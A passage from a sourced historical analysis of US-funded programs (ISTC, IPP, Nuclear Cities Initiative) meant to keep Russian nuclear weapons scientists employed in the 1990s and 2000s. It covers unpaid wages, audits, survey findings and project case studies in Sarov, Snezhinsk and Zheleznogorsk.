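The part-time work led to the most serious objection to the ISTC. In its 1995 audit, GAO thought the center had made a good beginning. Scientists at three institutes said their grants had helped them survive and had been important in redirecting their research. The program's materials often called grant recipients "former" weapons scientists, but GAO found that many still worked for weapons institutes. Some spent as little as 10 percent of their time on the center's projects. They were free to spend the rest on Russian weapons, and neither the center nor the State Department could check whether they did.

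Newspapers had already obtained a draft of the audit, and in May 1995 the Wall Street Journal ran a story headlined "Draft Report Says U.S. May Be Aiding Russian Nuclear-Arms, Nerve-Gas Work". GAO's own claim was weaker than the headline. The National Research Council later investigated the charge and found no evidence that the center's money had supported military work.

ISTC officials replied that they had never meant to stop Russians from working on Russian weapons. They wanted to offer enough other work that scientists would be less tempted to sell their skills abroad. The center prohibited using its money for weapons work, and its officials doubted that most grant holders were working on anything besides their funded projects.

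This answers the charge in the newspapers well, but it is a weaker answer to the charge that grants freed up an institute's own money. The National Research Council mentions that directors could reallocate the rest of a grant holder's salary to keep pay roughly equal among employees. If a director did this, part of the grant in effect paid colleagues who did not work on the project. The grants also made it easier to avoid layoffs. Sarov's institute had cut staff largely by privatizing services, and had hardly reduced its number of scientists and engineers. By 2001, American officials took the problem seriously enough to consider, for each proposal, whether the money might sustain a weapons institute that would otherwise have shrunk.

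Some subsidy therefore seems very likely, but it was probably modest. If everyone at Sarov's institute earned $100 a month, its payroll was $24 million a year, and the grants would have increased that by a little over a tenth.

How much this matters depends on what the money was for. The center aimed to keep weapons scientists from working for countries such as Iran, and a warhead designer who spent half the year on pipeline leaks and the other half on Russian warheads met that aim. Members of Congress who feared they were paying for Russia's future military strength saw funding the same designer as a bad use of American money. The Nunn-Lugar law had encouraged both views. It addressed the spread of weapons knowledge, but also barred help with destroying weapons for any state that was not committed to forgoing military modernization beyond its legitimate defense needs.

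### The National Research Council's verdict

In May 1995 the Defense Department asked for an outside evaluation and paid for it with Nunn-Lugar money. The National Research Council published the evaluation in 1996 as *An Assessment of the International Science and Technology Center*. Members of a ten-person committee, which included Zinberg, went to Russia in November 1995, and smaller groups returned in May 1996. They visited, or met representatives of, 13 institutes with ISTC grants and spoke with about 100 scientists.

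The committee concluded that the center had met its main goal of giving weapons scientists civilian work. About 12,500 people had received some salary support, and the committee thought the research was of high quality. The scientists the committee met were earning enough to stay at their institutes. One of them said that the center, unlike many institutions in Russia, was not corrupt.

The committee had much weaker evidence on whether the grants had prevented proliferation. It had no comparison group of similar scientists without grants, and the center's staff had helped to arrange the visits. Nobody told the committee that core weapons scientists had left for hostile countries, but an institute director would have had little reason to volunteer this. The committee credited the center as "a positive contributing factor" in the absence of known defections, which is plausible, but the visits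 could not establish it. Later surveys tested whether grants changed what scientists were willing to do.

The committee thought the risk of recruitment was lower at Sarov than elsewhere, because the city was remote and the government tightly controlled movement. Yet the largest number of grants went to Sarov and Snezhinsk. The center evidently chose people more for what they knew than for how easily they could leave. This makes sense if a single experienced designer could do enormous damage, and the committee also sensed growing dissatisfaction at Sarov. But only 7 percent of the scientists on ISTC grants had a background in chemical or biological weapons, which the committee considered far too low for the threat.

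The committee also wanted more foreign involvement, because it believed that scientists with Western colleagues would be less likely to accept offers from hostile governments. Many foreign collaborators did very little after lending their names to a proposal, perhaps making one short visit a year, and researchers at Sarov and elsewhere complained about this. The center's rules contributed to the problem by barring collaborators from using grant money to travel to Russia.

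#### Little progress toward the market

The center was least successful at helping weapons scientists find paying customers, an effort in which the committee saw "only limited success". The best case it found was a researcher at a Moscow electronics institute who had started a company to make laser measuring instruments. He had more orders than he could accept and was setting up a subsidiary in Germany. A group at Sarov had orders for about 150 miniature sensors and believed it could sell tens of thousands, but it had no factory and no American contacts. No private American company had invested in Sarov.

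The committee blamed both the scientists and the state of Russian industry. Most weapons scientists had no experience of finding out what customers wanted, and tended to assume that a good product would sell itself. Russian industry was in such poor condition that it had little money for new technology, so even a scientist with excellent business sense would have struggled to sell to it. Two US Energy Department programs, Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention from 1994 and the Nuclear Cities Initiative from 1998, addressed the commercial problem more directly.

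This failure threatened the rest of the center's work because its funders had planned to support it only temporarily. According to the National Research Council's *Future ISTC Objectives and Goals*, they saw the center as a response to a crisis that a market economy would eventually relieve. In 1995 the State Department planned to spend $18 million a year on the center through 1998, then reduce this to almost nothing by 2003. It expected other US agencies and commercial partners to take over, but could not give GAO a detailed analysis to support the figures. By March 2001, private companies had provided $5.7 million, or 2 percent, of the Moscow center's $283 million in project funding.

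## 1995 to 2000: unpaid wages in the nuclear cities

The Russian government budgeted money for the nuclear cities every year, but the Finance Ministry released only part of it, usually late. According to The Moscow Times' *Russian Nuclear Sites Safety Refuted*, workers in the closed cities of Siberia and the Urals had already gone four months without pay by August 1994.

On 20 June 1995 Stepan Sulakshin, who chaired a Duma subcommittee on the defense industry, sent an urgent message about Sarov to Oleg Lobov, the secretary of Russia's Security Council. The National Security Archive's *Government Telegram* is an English translation of the message. Sulakshin wrote that the weapons institute had received only half of its authorized money and had none left to pay May wages. In 1992 President Yeltsin had ordered priority salaries for its specialists, at 14.6 times the minimum wage, but nobody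 had carried out the order. The government was also ignoring two later presidential decrees and one of its own resolutions. Staff had begun to hold spontaneous rallies. ICEM, an international federation of trade unions, reported that nuclear workers in the Urals later made a similar complaint in an open letter to Yeltsin, and that staff at Snezhinsk, then unpaid for three to four months, often went to work hungry.

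The Finance Ministry, which Sulakshin suspected of sabotage, may simply have had too little cash. Times Higher Education reported that the government deferred wages for everyone on the state payroll whenever it ran short. Tax revenue was also unreliable. Harris (1998), in *The Future of the Nuclear Weapon Complexes of Russia and the USA*, heard that regional governors were refusing to collect taxes. Without enough revenue, the nuclear centers could go unpaid even if Yeltsin gave them priority by decree.

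### Wages from bank loans

When an institute's money was late, it could leave its staff unpaid or borrow. *Retooling Russia's Nuclear Cities* (Bunn, Bukharin and colleagues, written in mid-1998) reports that the nuclear facilities took out high-interest loans from Russian banks to pay people and had no means of repaying them. Vladimir Nechai, the director of the Snezhinsk institute, told the head of Los Alamos that he had taken out such loans, according to *Suicide and Resignation at Russian Nuclear Weapons Labs* (Goodwin, 1997).

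Borrowing could cover a short delay in funding, but interest made a long delay much more expensive. Bank lending rates in Russia averaged nearly 150 percent a year in 1996, although consumer prices rose by only about 22 percent. Snezhinsk's institute had about 11,000 employees. If each earned $100 a month, one month's payroll was $1.1 million, and borrowing that amount at the average rate would have cost about $670,000 in interest after five months. By then the institute would have owed four more months of wages.

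Foreign money helped only a little. The directors of the two design institutes told Bunn and colleagues that cooperative programs, including ISTC grants, provided 7 percent of Sarov's budget and 9 percent of Snezhinsk's in 1996.

### The death of Vladimir Nechai

Nechai, a theoretical physicist and weapons designer, had run the Snezhinsk institute for eight years. He died in his office on 30 October 1996, apparently by suicide. His staff had gone unpaid for about five months. His deputy, Vladislav Nikitin, said that Nechai had been under constant stress from trying to keep the institute running. Nikitin told Reeves that nobody had replied to the institute's letters to Yeltsin, parliament and Prime Minister Viktor Chernomyrdin (Reeves, 1996, *Bills drive top Russian scientist to suicide*).

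Some later writers attribute Nechai's death to the unpaid wages. Theodore Gerber, in a memo for PONARS Eurasia, writes that Nechai could no longer bear being unable to help employees who were "close to starvation". Bunn and colleagues mention a note that reportedly expressed shame at facing unpaid staff. The earliest reports are more cautious. Neither Nikitin nor the investigators could say exactly what led to his death. Goodwin describes only a note to Nechai's wife about his burial, and thought his motives might never be known. Nechai's colleagues agreed that the unpaid wages distressed him deeply, but this does not establish that they were the only cause of his death.

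Vladimir Belugin had resigned as director of Sarov's institute a few weeks earlier. Scientists there said he left because of ill health, though he had also admitted he was frustrated with Minatom. Both of Russia's weapons design institutes lost their directors that autumn.

The day after Nechai's death, nuclear scientists called on the government to fund research urgently, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Scientists Appeal to Russian Government* (1996). By 1 December the government had given Minatom only half of its 1996 budget, according to *Russian budget-cutters court environmental disaster* in Green Left, a left-wing Australian newspaper. On 11 December more than 100 representatives of the plants that build and dismantle warheads picketed the government's headquarters in Moscow. The Jamestown Foundation's *Russian Nuclear Weapons Workers Protest* (1996) quotes a union official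 as saying that the government owed them 1.3 trillion rubles, or about $235 million.

According to Bunn and colleagues, Viktor Mikhailov, the minister of atomic energy, said in February 1998 that his facilities had never been funded as badly as in 1997. That year the facilities again received half of their budgeted funding.

### Strikes and the August 1998 crisis

Sarov's workers were formally barred from striking. On 16 September 1997, with wages three months late, they gathered after working hours to protest, as Kudrik (1997) reported for Bellona, a Norwegian environmental organization. Workers in several closed cities in the Urals held similar protests.

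*Conversion Challenges in Russian Nuclear Cities* (Rumyantsev and Kholodov, 2003), by two specialists at a development center in Snezhinsk, puts the wage arrears at Sarov's institute in 1997 at 100 billion rubles, which was about $17 million, or roughly $900 per employee. Kudrik puts the state's wage debt to the city at about half a million dollars. That must be far too low, because it would be less than $30 for each of the institute's employees after three months without pay.

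By the following summer workers were striking. Harris visited Sarov in mid-July 1998 with a delegation from Pugwash, an international organization of scientists concerned with nuclear weapons. He wrote that pay was up to three months late and that protest strikes were "not uncommon". Thousands of the institute's workers went on strike on 23 July. Bunn and colleagues describe delays of more than seven months for many people at the key weapons institutes that spring. Delays probably varied between institutes and departments, and Harris may have been relying on what managers told the delegation.

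On 17 August the government devalued the ruble and stopped paying much of its domestic debt. The ruble lost about two-thirds of its value against the dollar in three weeks, and consumer prices rose by more than a third in September alone. Workers still waiting for their spring wages could now buy much less with them.

Protests began at Snezhinsk and Sarov on 7 September 1998, and the next day about 100 scientists started picketing Minatom's headquarters in Moscow. The Jamestown Foundation's *Nuclear Workers Picket Over Wages, Funding* reports wage delays of three to ten months across the industry. A workers' representative said the state owed Minatom more than 3 trillion rubles, including 2.7 trillion for defense orders. These were presumably old rubles, since Russia had removed three zeros from its currency that January.

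In another Bellona report, Nilsen (1998) wrote that the state owed nuclear defense workers more than $421 million in back pay. This is probably the same debt, because 2.7 trillion old rubles was worth about $421 million just before the devaluation. If so, the state owed the money for weapons orders, and only part of it was for wages. The debt's dollar value had also fallen by about two-thirds by the time of the protests.

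According to Times Higher Education, the government that took office in September paid its debts to nuclear and arms workers but at the same time decided to cut 45,000 jobs in the sector by the end of the year. Workers could win their unpaid wages through drastic action such as a hunger strike, but the government would usually fall behind again within a few months. The job cuts do not seem to have reached the closed cities on anything like the planned scale. Bukharin (1999), in *Stewards and Custodians*, still puts the workforce of the cities' nuclear facilities at about 130,000, the same figure Bunn and colleagues gave a year earlier.

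### Tax privileges

Sarov's institute could not pay its staff on time, but the city government was in much better financial shape. The 1992 law on closed cities let these cities keep all the taxes they collected and offer tax breaks to investors, according to a second Bellona report, by Kudrik (1998). Elsewhere in Russia, most taxes went to the federal government.

The cities used the law to create investment zones. A company could register in Sarov, do business elsewhere and pay much less tax. In return, it paid part of the savings into funds for new businesses, city infrastructure and police. More than a hundred businesses had registered by mid-1998. Rumyantsev and Kholodov write that in 1997 the city budget received 82 billion rubles and the outside businesses received 246 billion, apparently in tax savings.

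The managers of Sarov's business fund said that none of its money went to the nuclear institute. The institute owed 100 billion rubles in unpaid wages, more than the city's whole budget. Russia was in effect giving up a large amount of tax to help a weapons city, but most of the benefit went to companies that did not need to operate there. Their share would have covered the unpaid wages more than twice.

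The Finance Ministry wanted this revenue back, and the International Monetary Fund was pressing Russia to collect more tax. On 20 February 1998 the Duma approved amendments to end the cities' right to keep local taxes. Officials in Sarov warned that this would increase social tensions and endanger nuclear safety. Sokova dates the tax right to a 1998 amendment, which is hard to reconcile with the businesses that had registered in Sarov by 1997. Sokova also reports accusations that local officials took kickbacks from outside firms.

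The tax privileges ended with a new tax code in 1999 and the federal budget laws for 2000 and 2001. Special funds for business projects replaced them, but Rumyantsev and Kholodov judge the funds ineffective. Most of the jobs the funds created were at municipal enterprises or existed only on paper.

### Low pay instead of dismissals

The institutes had far more staff than their remaining weapons work required. By the end of 1996 weapons design was less than a fifth of the work at Sarov and Snezhinsk. By 1998 Russia was producing new and replacement warheads at less than a tenth of its former rate. But the directors still tried to support almost everyone, so most salaries were low and late. Sarov's institute had about 25,000 staff in the 1980s, 20,000 in the mid-1990s, and still 18,000 to 20,000 in 1998.

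Bunn and colleagues attribute this to the directors' fear of a "social explosion". Many staff were also past retirement age and depended on their wages. Participants at a meeting of the nuclear weapons complex's unions said that taking jobs from these pensioners would be "a crime", especially in the closed cities.

The policy did prevent mass unemployment in cities with almost no other employers. Registered unemployment in the nuclear cities averaged about 3.5 percent in 1997, although the real rate was probably higher and many people with jobs had little to do. The policy also kept specialists under supervision. According to Rumyantsev and Kholodov, a commission decided how long each specialist in a closed city had to wait before getting a passport for foreign travel. The authorities had less control over people who left the city, and those people still knew what they had learned there,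 so an underpaid weapons designer who stayed was probably less of a leak risk than an unemployed one who had moved away.

As a result of the policy, the institutes kept their older staff and lost younger people. Those with better prospects elsewhere had the most reason to leave, and Bukharin reports that specialists who had started their careers in the late 1970s and 1980s were taking commercial jobs. Few new people replaced them. Young people did not want to apply, and managers under pressure to reduce staff avoided hiring so they would not have to push out veterans. The table shows the age of researchers at the two institutes, using data Bukharin reproduces.

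| Institute | Age | 1985 | 1990 | 1994 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarov | Under 30 | 10.4% | 5.2% | 0.8% |
| Sarov | 30 to 50 | 69.5% | 67.1% | 64.7% |
| Sarov | Over 50 | 20.1% | 27.7% | 34.5% |
| Snezhinsk | Under 30 | 3.6% | 2.6% | 1.3% |
| Snezhinsk | 30 to 50 | 67.1% | 50.9% | 44.0% |
| Snezhinsk | Over 50 | 29.3% | 46.5% | 54.7% |

Unpaid wages cannot fully explain why the research staff aged. At Snezhinsk, the share of researchers over 50 rose by 17 percentage points between 1985 and 1990, before the Soviet Union broke up, and by only 8 points in the next four years. Hiring had been very low since the late 1980s, and the funding crisis made it harder to resume.

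Bukharin estimated that without new hiring Snezhinsk's institute would have less than half its staff left by 2005, and would practically cease to exist ten years later. Small teams trained new members on the job, so the institute could lose tacit knowledge if older members retired before anyone joined. Minatom was less worried. It surveyed more than 100 key positions and areas of expertise and found over 90 percent filled. But the survey also covered civilian facilities, and Bukharin suspected that the weapons institutes were worse off than average.

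Better pensions would have made it easier to replace older staff. About a fifth of the workforce at Sarov's institute had reached retirement age, and many stayed because pensions were small and irregular. The director, Radiy Ilkaev, thought an extra $500 a year for each retiree could solve the problem. For a fifth of the staff, this would have cost around $2 million a year, but the budget crisis made even that hard to fund.

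The government had only postponed the dismissals. In the summer of 1998 it adopted a plan to cut the defense workforce in the closed cities from about 75,000 to 40,000 by 2005. Sarov's institute was to lose about 8,000 people and Snezhinsk's about 5,000.

### Tikhonov's survey

The most detailed evidence on how residents coped comes from a survey by Valentin Tikhonov, a Russian sociologist who specialized in migration. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace commissioned the survey and published it in March 2001. Tikhonov had already studied the closed cities several times in the 1990s, and according to RFE/RL (2001) he could work in areas still closed to Western scholars. The survey covered five nuclear cities (Sarov, Snezhinsk, Seversk, Zarechny and Trekhgorny) and missile enterprises in Miass, Votkinsk and Korolev.

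Tikhonov found that more than 62 percent of employees in the nuclear cities earned less than $50 a month. Among the experts, 58 percent had to take second jobs and 89 percent said their living conditions had declined since 1992. Carnegie's summary gives no sample size or fieldwork dates, so it is hard to judge how precise these percentages are. The dates matter particularly for the salaries, because a worker on 1,200 rubles a month earned about $190 at the July 1998 exchange rate but less than $60 at the December rate. Living standards fell much less than dollar salaries after the devaluation, because most of what people bought was priced in rubles.

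In the nuclear cities, 14 percent of experts said they would like to work outside Russia, and 6 percent were interested in moving "any place at all". The same share of the 10,000 to 20,000 people at the core of Russian weapons research as the 14 percent would be 1,400 to 2,800 people. One respondent saw nothing wrong with working for whoever paid, since this was not "robbing or killing". But many of those who wanted to go abroad may have wanted an ordinary job in Europe or America. Alexander Pikayev, who helped introduce the study, said in Dawn's *Leftover nuclear nightmares* (2001) that many scientists had left the closed cities for the West.

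The missile specialists had suffered less but were more willing to leave. Only 28 percent had to take second jobs, and 67 percent reported a decline in economic conditions, yet 25 percent wanted to emigrate and 21 percent said they would work in another country's military complex. Hardship alone does not explain who wanted to leave. Missile staff had lived under fewer restrictions and perhaps found it easier to imagine leaving. The survey questions may also have differed between the two groups.

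### Why most people stayed

Bunn and colleagues write that only the "intense pride and patriotism" of Russia's nuclear experts had prevented a catastrophe. Three of the five authors served on a Russian-American advisory council with Evgeniy Avrorin, Nechai's successor, so they knew people at the institutes well. One leader of the September 1998 protests said that workers would maintain safety standards, which also fits this view. But an outsider would have trouble telling workers who stayed because they were patriotic from workers who stayed because they had nowhere else to go.

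The evidence is better that scientists stayed because they lacked alternatives. Two nuclear weapons institutes in Moscow reportedly lost two-thirds of their staff to better-paid jobs, while the one in Sarov lost about a fifth. Weapons scientists in Moscow were presumably about as patriotic as those in Sarov, but they could change employers without moving house. Most people in the closed cities could not afford an apartment in Moscow or another open city with jobs. Bunn and colleagues thought the institutes in Sarov and Snezhinsk might shrink as much as those in Moscow if their workers had other opportunities.

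The comparison with the Moscow institutes explains why people stayed in the closed cities better than it explains why so few are known to have sold weapons knowledge. Staff who left those institutes had apparently found better-paid jobs, which would have made a foreign offer less tempting. A specialist in Sarov or Snezhinsk who had no such alternative had more reason to consider a foreign offer.

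Exit controls made it harder to accept work abroad. Secrecy rules prevented almost all private foreign travel by key specialists and also restricted their families. A specialist who wanted to emigrate would have had to get a passport illegally or leave through another former Soviet country, and decide whether to bring their family. These controls must have discouraged many specialists from trying to leave, but did little to prevent them from selling advice from home.

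Second jobs supplemented wages that look too low to live on. Schweitzer (2000), in *Three Nuclear Cities with an Abundance of Technologies*, a study that included Snezhinsk, asks how scientists with incomes of less than $100 a month could afford cars. Unofficial earnings are a likely answer. They were often local, so they also gave people a reason to stay that is not reflected in official wage figures.

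It is harder to assess how much hope of recovery kept people in the cities. Schweitzer describes hopes rising whenever Moscow announced money for civilian work, and falling when the Finance Ministry withdrew it. Pay did eventually improve. In February 2003 the average salary at Snezhinsk's institute was $262 a month, compared with a recent average income of $146 per person in Russia. But nobody there could have known this in 1998, after years of broken promises, and more people probably stayed in Snezhinsk because apartments elsewhere were too expensive than because they were optimistic.

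## 1994 to 2007: attempts to create civilian jobs

People stayed in the closed cities partly because they could find no other work nearby, and research grants did little to change that. In 1998 the ISTC was spending about $10 million a year in the nuclear cities and supporting about a thousand scientists there. Officials in the cities estimated that 30,000 nuclear workers would need new jobs over the next few years, and that creating those jobs might take almost $1 billion of public and private investment. Bunn and colleagues, who reported these estimates, thought the research programs were important but "not enough".

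A grant also ended when its project did, whereas a self-supporting business could keep paying people after foreign governments lost interest. The US Energy Department ran two programs to create such businesses, Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention (IPP) from 1994 and the Nuclear Cities Initiative (NCI) from 1998.

### How IPP and NCI worked

IPP tried to turn the work of weapons institutes into products. Proposals usually came from the Energy Department's national laboratories, such as Los Alamos, though a Russian institute or an American company could also suggest one. The laboratories and other US agencies reviewed each proposal, and IPP's headquarters made the final decision. In many early projects, the American and Russian laboratories looked for promising technology with no company involved. Later the department required an American company to join each project and match the government's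 contribution in cash or in staff time and equipment. The Russians would develop the product and the company would help bring it to market, which was supposed to turn temporary research into permanent jobs.

One IPP project developed a low-cost artificial leg for developing countries. The department allocated $1.3 million to it, but Russian customs rejected a mislabeled testing device, which delayed the work by nearly a year.

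IPP paid its participants through the ISTC and two similar organizations, which let it avoid foreign taxes. It worked with about 200 institutes in several countries, but by early 2001 it had spent only about $13 million in the nuclear cities.

NCI aimed to change the economy of a whole city. Vice President Al Gore and Prime Minister Viktor Chernomyrdin announced it in March 1998, and the two countries signed an agreement that September. It was based largely on recommendations from the advisory council to which Bunn and two of his co-authors belonged, so they were arguing for their own proposal. The United States would help find investors, train people to write business plans, and share its experience of shrinking its own weapons complex. The Energy Department funded and approved the projects. A committee of senior officials from both countries met twice a year to oversee the program, but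 the department funded several major projects that Minatom did not support.

NCI could work only in the municipal part of each city, outside the separate fences around the weapons institutes. This presumably made the program easier for Russia's security services to accept. The Energy Department also hoped Russia would shrink the restricted areas as businesses grew outside them. But the rule could make projects unworkable. In Snezhinsk, officials would not let an American laboratory specialist see fiber-optic equipment for an NCI project, although he had seen the same equipment on an IPP visit two years earlier. The department canceled the project.

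The Nuclear Cities Initiative (NCI) began in Sarov, Snezhinsk and Zheleznogorsk. Zheleznogorsk's last plutonium reactor had to keep running to heat and power the city, but nobody paid for the plutonium any more. Most of the other cities that had made plutonium and enriched uranium were less desperate, because they earned money from foreign contracts and from diluting weapons uranium for sale to the United States. The cities that assembled warheads probably needed help badly, but Russia's security services kept them closed to nearly all foreigners. In 1999 GAO advised the Energy Department not to add more cities until NCI had produced results in the first three.

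### The 2001 audit of NCI

GAO audited NCI and reported in May 2001 that the program had spent $15.9 million by the end of 2000, about 70 percent of it in the United States. American laboratories accounted for $10.7 million. Their overhead charges came to $4.4 million, almost as much as the $4.7 million the program spent in Russia. Some laboratories charged overhead even for arranging travel.

Energy Department officials said these were start-up costs, which they expected to fall as private investors took over. Minatom's first deputy minister had understood that Russia would get about 65 percent of the money and asked what had happened to it. The US Congress was also unhappy and directed the department to spend no more than 49 percent of NCI's 2001 funds in the United States.

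The department credited NCI's 26 projects with employing about 370 people. Most worked part-time on research for American laboratories, and according to Russian officials, most of the scientists were still paid by the state to work on weapons. Russia had said it needed 30,000 to 50,000 new jobs. Even if each of the 370 jobs had fully replaced a weapons job, NCI would have met about 1 percent of that need in its first two years.

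Dividing $15.9 million by 370 gives about $43,000 per job. Bunn and colleagues estimated that a senior Russian scientist cost about $10,000 a year, so the same money could have paid for four years of full-time research. But the $43,000 figure is crude. It overstates the cost because some of the spending was not meant to create jobs directly, or went on preparing for jobs that did not exist yet. It also understates the cost by counting part-time jobs as whole ones, and nobody knew how long the jobs would last. The cities' own estimate of almost $1 billion for 30,000 jobs works out at about $33,000 each, but this was for jobs that would replace weapons work.

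In 1999, Energy Department officials thought NCI might receive as much as $600 million over five years. At $43,000 per job, that would have paid for about 14,000 jobs, less than half the number Russia said it needed.

#### Flower shops and school exchanges

About half of the projects were not designed to employ weapons scientists. The department had allocated about $1 million to community development, which included school exchanges and health care. It argued that better services would make the cities more attractive to investors, but none of the industry officials GAO interviewed said such services would make them more likely to invest.

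The department also gave the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development $1.5 million to set up small-business lending in the three cities. By February 2001 the bank had made 279 loans, averaging just under $4,000, mostly to shops and traders. Minatom's first deputy minister complained that the interest rate was about 38 percent, and that butcher shops and flower shops did nothing to make weapons scientists self-sufficient.

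He was right that a flower shop would not employ many physicists, but the loans were more relevant than he acknowledged. In Snezhinsk, about a third of the borrowers were former engineers, physicists or computer specialists from the institute. Some had left it in the early 1990s, so the loans did not draw all of them out of weapons work, but they helped former specialists earn a living in the city. Bunn and colleagues had expected many of the new jobs to be in ordinary small businesses.

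Eight projects aimed to create lasting commercial ventures, but only one had produced jobs by the time of the audit. In that project, six employees of Snezhinsk's institute had left to start a company that sold and serviced bar-code equipment. NCI allocated $395,000 to it.

#### The Energy Department's reply

The department accepted GAO's recommendations, but objected that the auditors had judged NCI mainly by the number of jobs. It said NCI was also meant to shrink the weapons complex by giving the cities a more varied economy. Minatom wanted money for large top-down projects, while the department believed in "growth from below", which had worked in American communities that lost weapons plants. The department also pointed out that the program was less than two and a half years old.

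The last point is reasonable, since few new businesses employ many people after two years, and Russia's financial crisis had begun a month before the two countries signed the agreement. The comparison with American communities is weaker. GAO answered that the two countries' economies and political systems were too different. Customers of a company opening near a former American weapons plant also did not have to pass through a guarded fence to reach it. GAO also noted that the agreement's stated purpose was to create new jobs for displaced workers.

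GAO also criticized NCI for approving projects without a full review in order to start quickly and engage the Russians. Until January 2001, NCI did not require a business partner or evidence that a product would sell. IPP already had such rules, so NCI's being a new program does not excuse their absence. GAO thought that most of NCI's early commercial projects would have failed IPP's review.

### Four cases

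The table, which uses figures from GAO's 2001 audit, shows how differently three NCI projects and one private venture turned out. The number of jobs at the computing center is an estimate based on its share of NCI's work.

| Venture | City | US government money | Jobs by early 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Computing Center | Sarov | $4.3 million allocated; $1.2 million spent | About 150, part-time |
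| Dialysis plant | Sarov | $2.8 million allocated by NCI and IPP | None; 150 planned |
| Canola oil | Zheleznogorsk | $302,000 allocated; $114,000 spent | None |
| US computer company | Sarov | None | About 100, full-time |

#### The computing center

The Open Computing Center began as a way to settle a dispute over illegal exports. IBM's Russian subsidiary started negotiating with Sarov's weapons institute in early 1995, and a year later applied for an American license to export one computer model. In September 1996, before getting an answer, it sold the institute 16 high-speed computers of a different model with the help of two Russian companies. The Commerce Department rejected the application in October, and the subsidiary sold a seventeenth computer in November. The 17 computers cost $2.1 million in total, according to Arms Control Today's *IBM Fined $8.67 Million for Supercomputer Sale*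 (1998).

The institute had said the computers were for peaceful purposes, but in January 1997 Minister Mikhailov announced that Russia would use them to maintain its nuclear arsenal. IBM's subsidiary pleaded guilty the following year and received the maximum fine, about four times the price of the computers. Russia refused to return the first 16 and said it did not know where the other one was.

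In September 1999 the Energy Department announced that the 16 computers had moved from the weapons institute to a new civilian center, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. HPCs to Be Moved to Russian Civilian Center*. In exchange, NCI would support the center. American export limits announced that summer would have allowed a civilian buyer in Russia, but not a weapons institute, to purchase computers this fast, so the United States was paying to make the sale resemble one it would have permitted.

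The center's staff wrote software and built computer models for Los Alamos, including models for the oil and gas industry. A Los Alamos official said that the laboratory had not benefited directly from the research, but that the work made the Russians more attractive to Western companies. By 2001 this had begun to bring in contracts. An international bank had hired the center to develop electronic banking software, and an American engineering software company signed a contract with it that March, after NCI had paid for a trial project. But the center had moved the computers out of weapons work more completely than the staff, who still worked part-time on weapons at the institute.

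Energy Department officials thought the center could employ more than 500 people by 2005. They expected a second center, in Snezhinsk, to employ up to 120 weapons specialists in its first year, according to the Washington File's *Former "Nuclear City" Opens Non-Weapons Computer Center* (2000). It is not clear whether either center came close to these numbers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a private American foundation, later supported SaravLabs, a Sarov company that sold research in engineering and computational physics, according to NTI's *New Opportunities for Russia's Closed Cities*. The company may have continued some of the first center's work.

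#### The dialysis plant

Avangard, a plant in Sarov, was the first in the Soviet Union to make nuclear weapons on an industrial scale. It had also made kidney dialysis machines for several years. The Nuclear Cities Initiative (NCI) helped convert some of its weapons buildings into a commercial technopark and introduced the plant to Fresenius Medical Care, the largest dialysis provider in the United States. Fresenius wanted to enter the Russian market and expected to employ about 150 of Avangard's weapons workers full-time and perhaps 1,000 later.

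In January 2001 a Fresenius official hoped to start production by the end of the year. In September the partners formed a joint venture, FRESAR, to make disposable parts for dialysis, but they now expected the assembly lines to be ready by the end of 2003, according to NNSA's *Joint Venture Established Between Russian Weapons Plant And the Largest Dialysis Provider* (2001). The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is the part of the Energy Department that ran both programs. It is unclear whether FRESAR ever made anything.

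The project may have done more for the other goal, shrinking the weapons complex. Arms Control Today's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Program Expires* credits NCI with helping to close one of the largest Soviet warhead factories, Avangard in Sarov, and turn it into a computer center. The claim about the computer center probably confuses Avangard with the Open Computing Center, which was in an ordinary office building. It is also uncertain how much NCI contributed to the closure. In February 1998, before NCI existed, Mikhailov announced that two of Russia's four warhead assembly plants would stop military work by 2000. If Avangard was one of them, NCI helped carry out a decision that Russia had already made.

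#### Canola in Zheleznogorsk

The canola project was to begin by testing whether the crop would grow around Zheleznogorsk. Its oil could have gone into food, animal feed, fuel or soap. The weapons institute liked the idea, but the mayor preferred barley, which could feed livestock and be made into beer and vodka that the city could tax. When the American laboratory official in charge tried to visit the city to promote canola, the authorities would not let her in. The Energy Department canceled the project.

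The canola project would have done little for Zheleznogorsk's specialists even with a good harvest, because growing and pressing canola did not use their experience with plutonium. A second canceled project in the city, to recycle mercury lamps, did use the institute's own technology. It failed because NCI could not work in the restricted area and Minatom would not let the technology leave it.

#### The company that came without aid

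The most successful commercial venture GAO found had received no US government help. In the early 1990s a Russian-speaking employee of a major American computer company suggested hiring mathematicians in Sarov, who were highly skilled and had low salaries. The company started with fewer than ten people there and had about 100 after seven years. They worked full-time on software and earned up to three times their former pay. Unlike most people in NCI projects, they had left the weapons institute, although the institute owned part of the operation.

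GAO does not name the company, but it was almost certainly Intel. Bunn and colleagues mention an Intel contract with Sarov scientists for software related to new chips. Metro reported during Dmitry Medvedev's presidency, which began in 2008, that residents of Sarov were making computer chips for Intel, though they were more likely still writing software. Either way, the work had apparently lasted at least 14 years, longer than NCI.

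Software suited a closed city unusually well because it did not require a new factory, and the finished product could leave without a truck passing through the gates. The company also hired people for skills it already needed, instead of looking for a market for something the institute had invented. The company's official in charge of its Sarov work advised NCI to do the same and link Russian researchers with Western companies.

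Aid may still have been useful, because the company could choose the most employable people in the city, and a machinist from the warhead plant had much less to offer it. The company's official also thought that NCI could help other companies by keeping in touch with Minatom and the city authorities.

### Permits and refusals

Even this company had found it hard to get into Sarov regularly, though access had improved. Foreign visitors had to apply for a permit at least 45 days in advance, and the authorities did not always grant it. The delay inconvenienced grant programs, but a factory with a broken machine could not wait six weeks for a foreign engineer. Several industry representatives told GAO that the wait would cause serious problems for their businesses. The European Bank had to bring people out of the cities to train them as loan officers.

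The Energy Department gave GAO a list of 25 times that access was refused between the spring of 1999 and February 2001. Twelve of the refusals involved Zheleznogorsk. Those refused included a US senator, a member of the House of Representatives and the commander of American strategic nuclear forces. A dispute over access also led to the cancellation of the joint committee's meeting in November 2000. GAO's auditors got into Sarov but not into Avangard.

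Minatom called the problem greatly exaggerated and said that "hundreds" of officials had visited Russia for NCI. The list of refused visits does not show whether Minatom was right, because it omits the number of successful requests, and Russia later approved many of the visits it had refused. But most of the visitors were officials whose employer was paying for the program, while a company deciding where to build could choose an open city instead.

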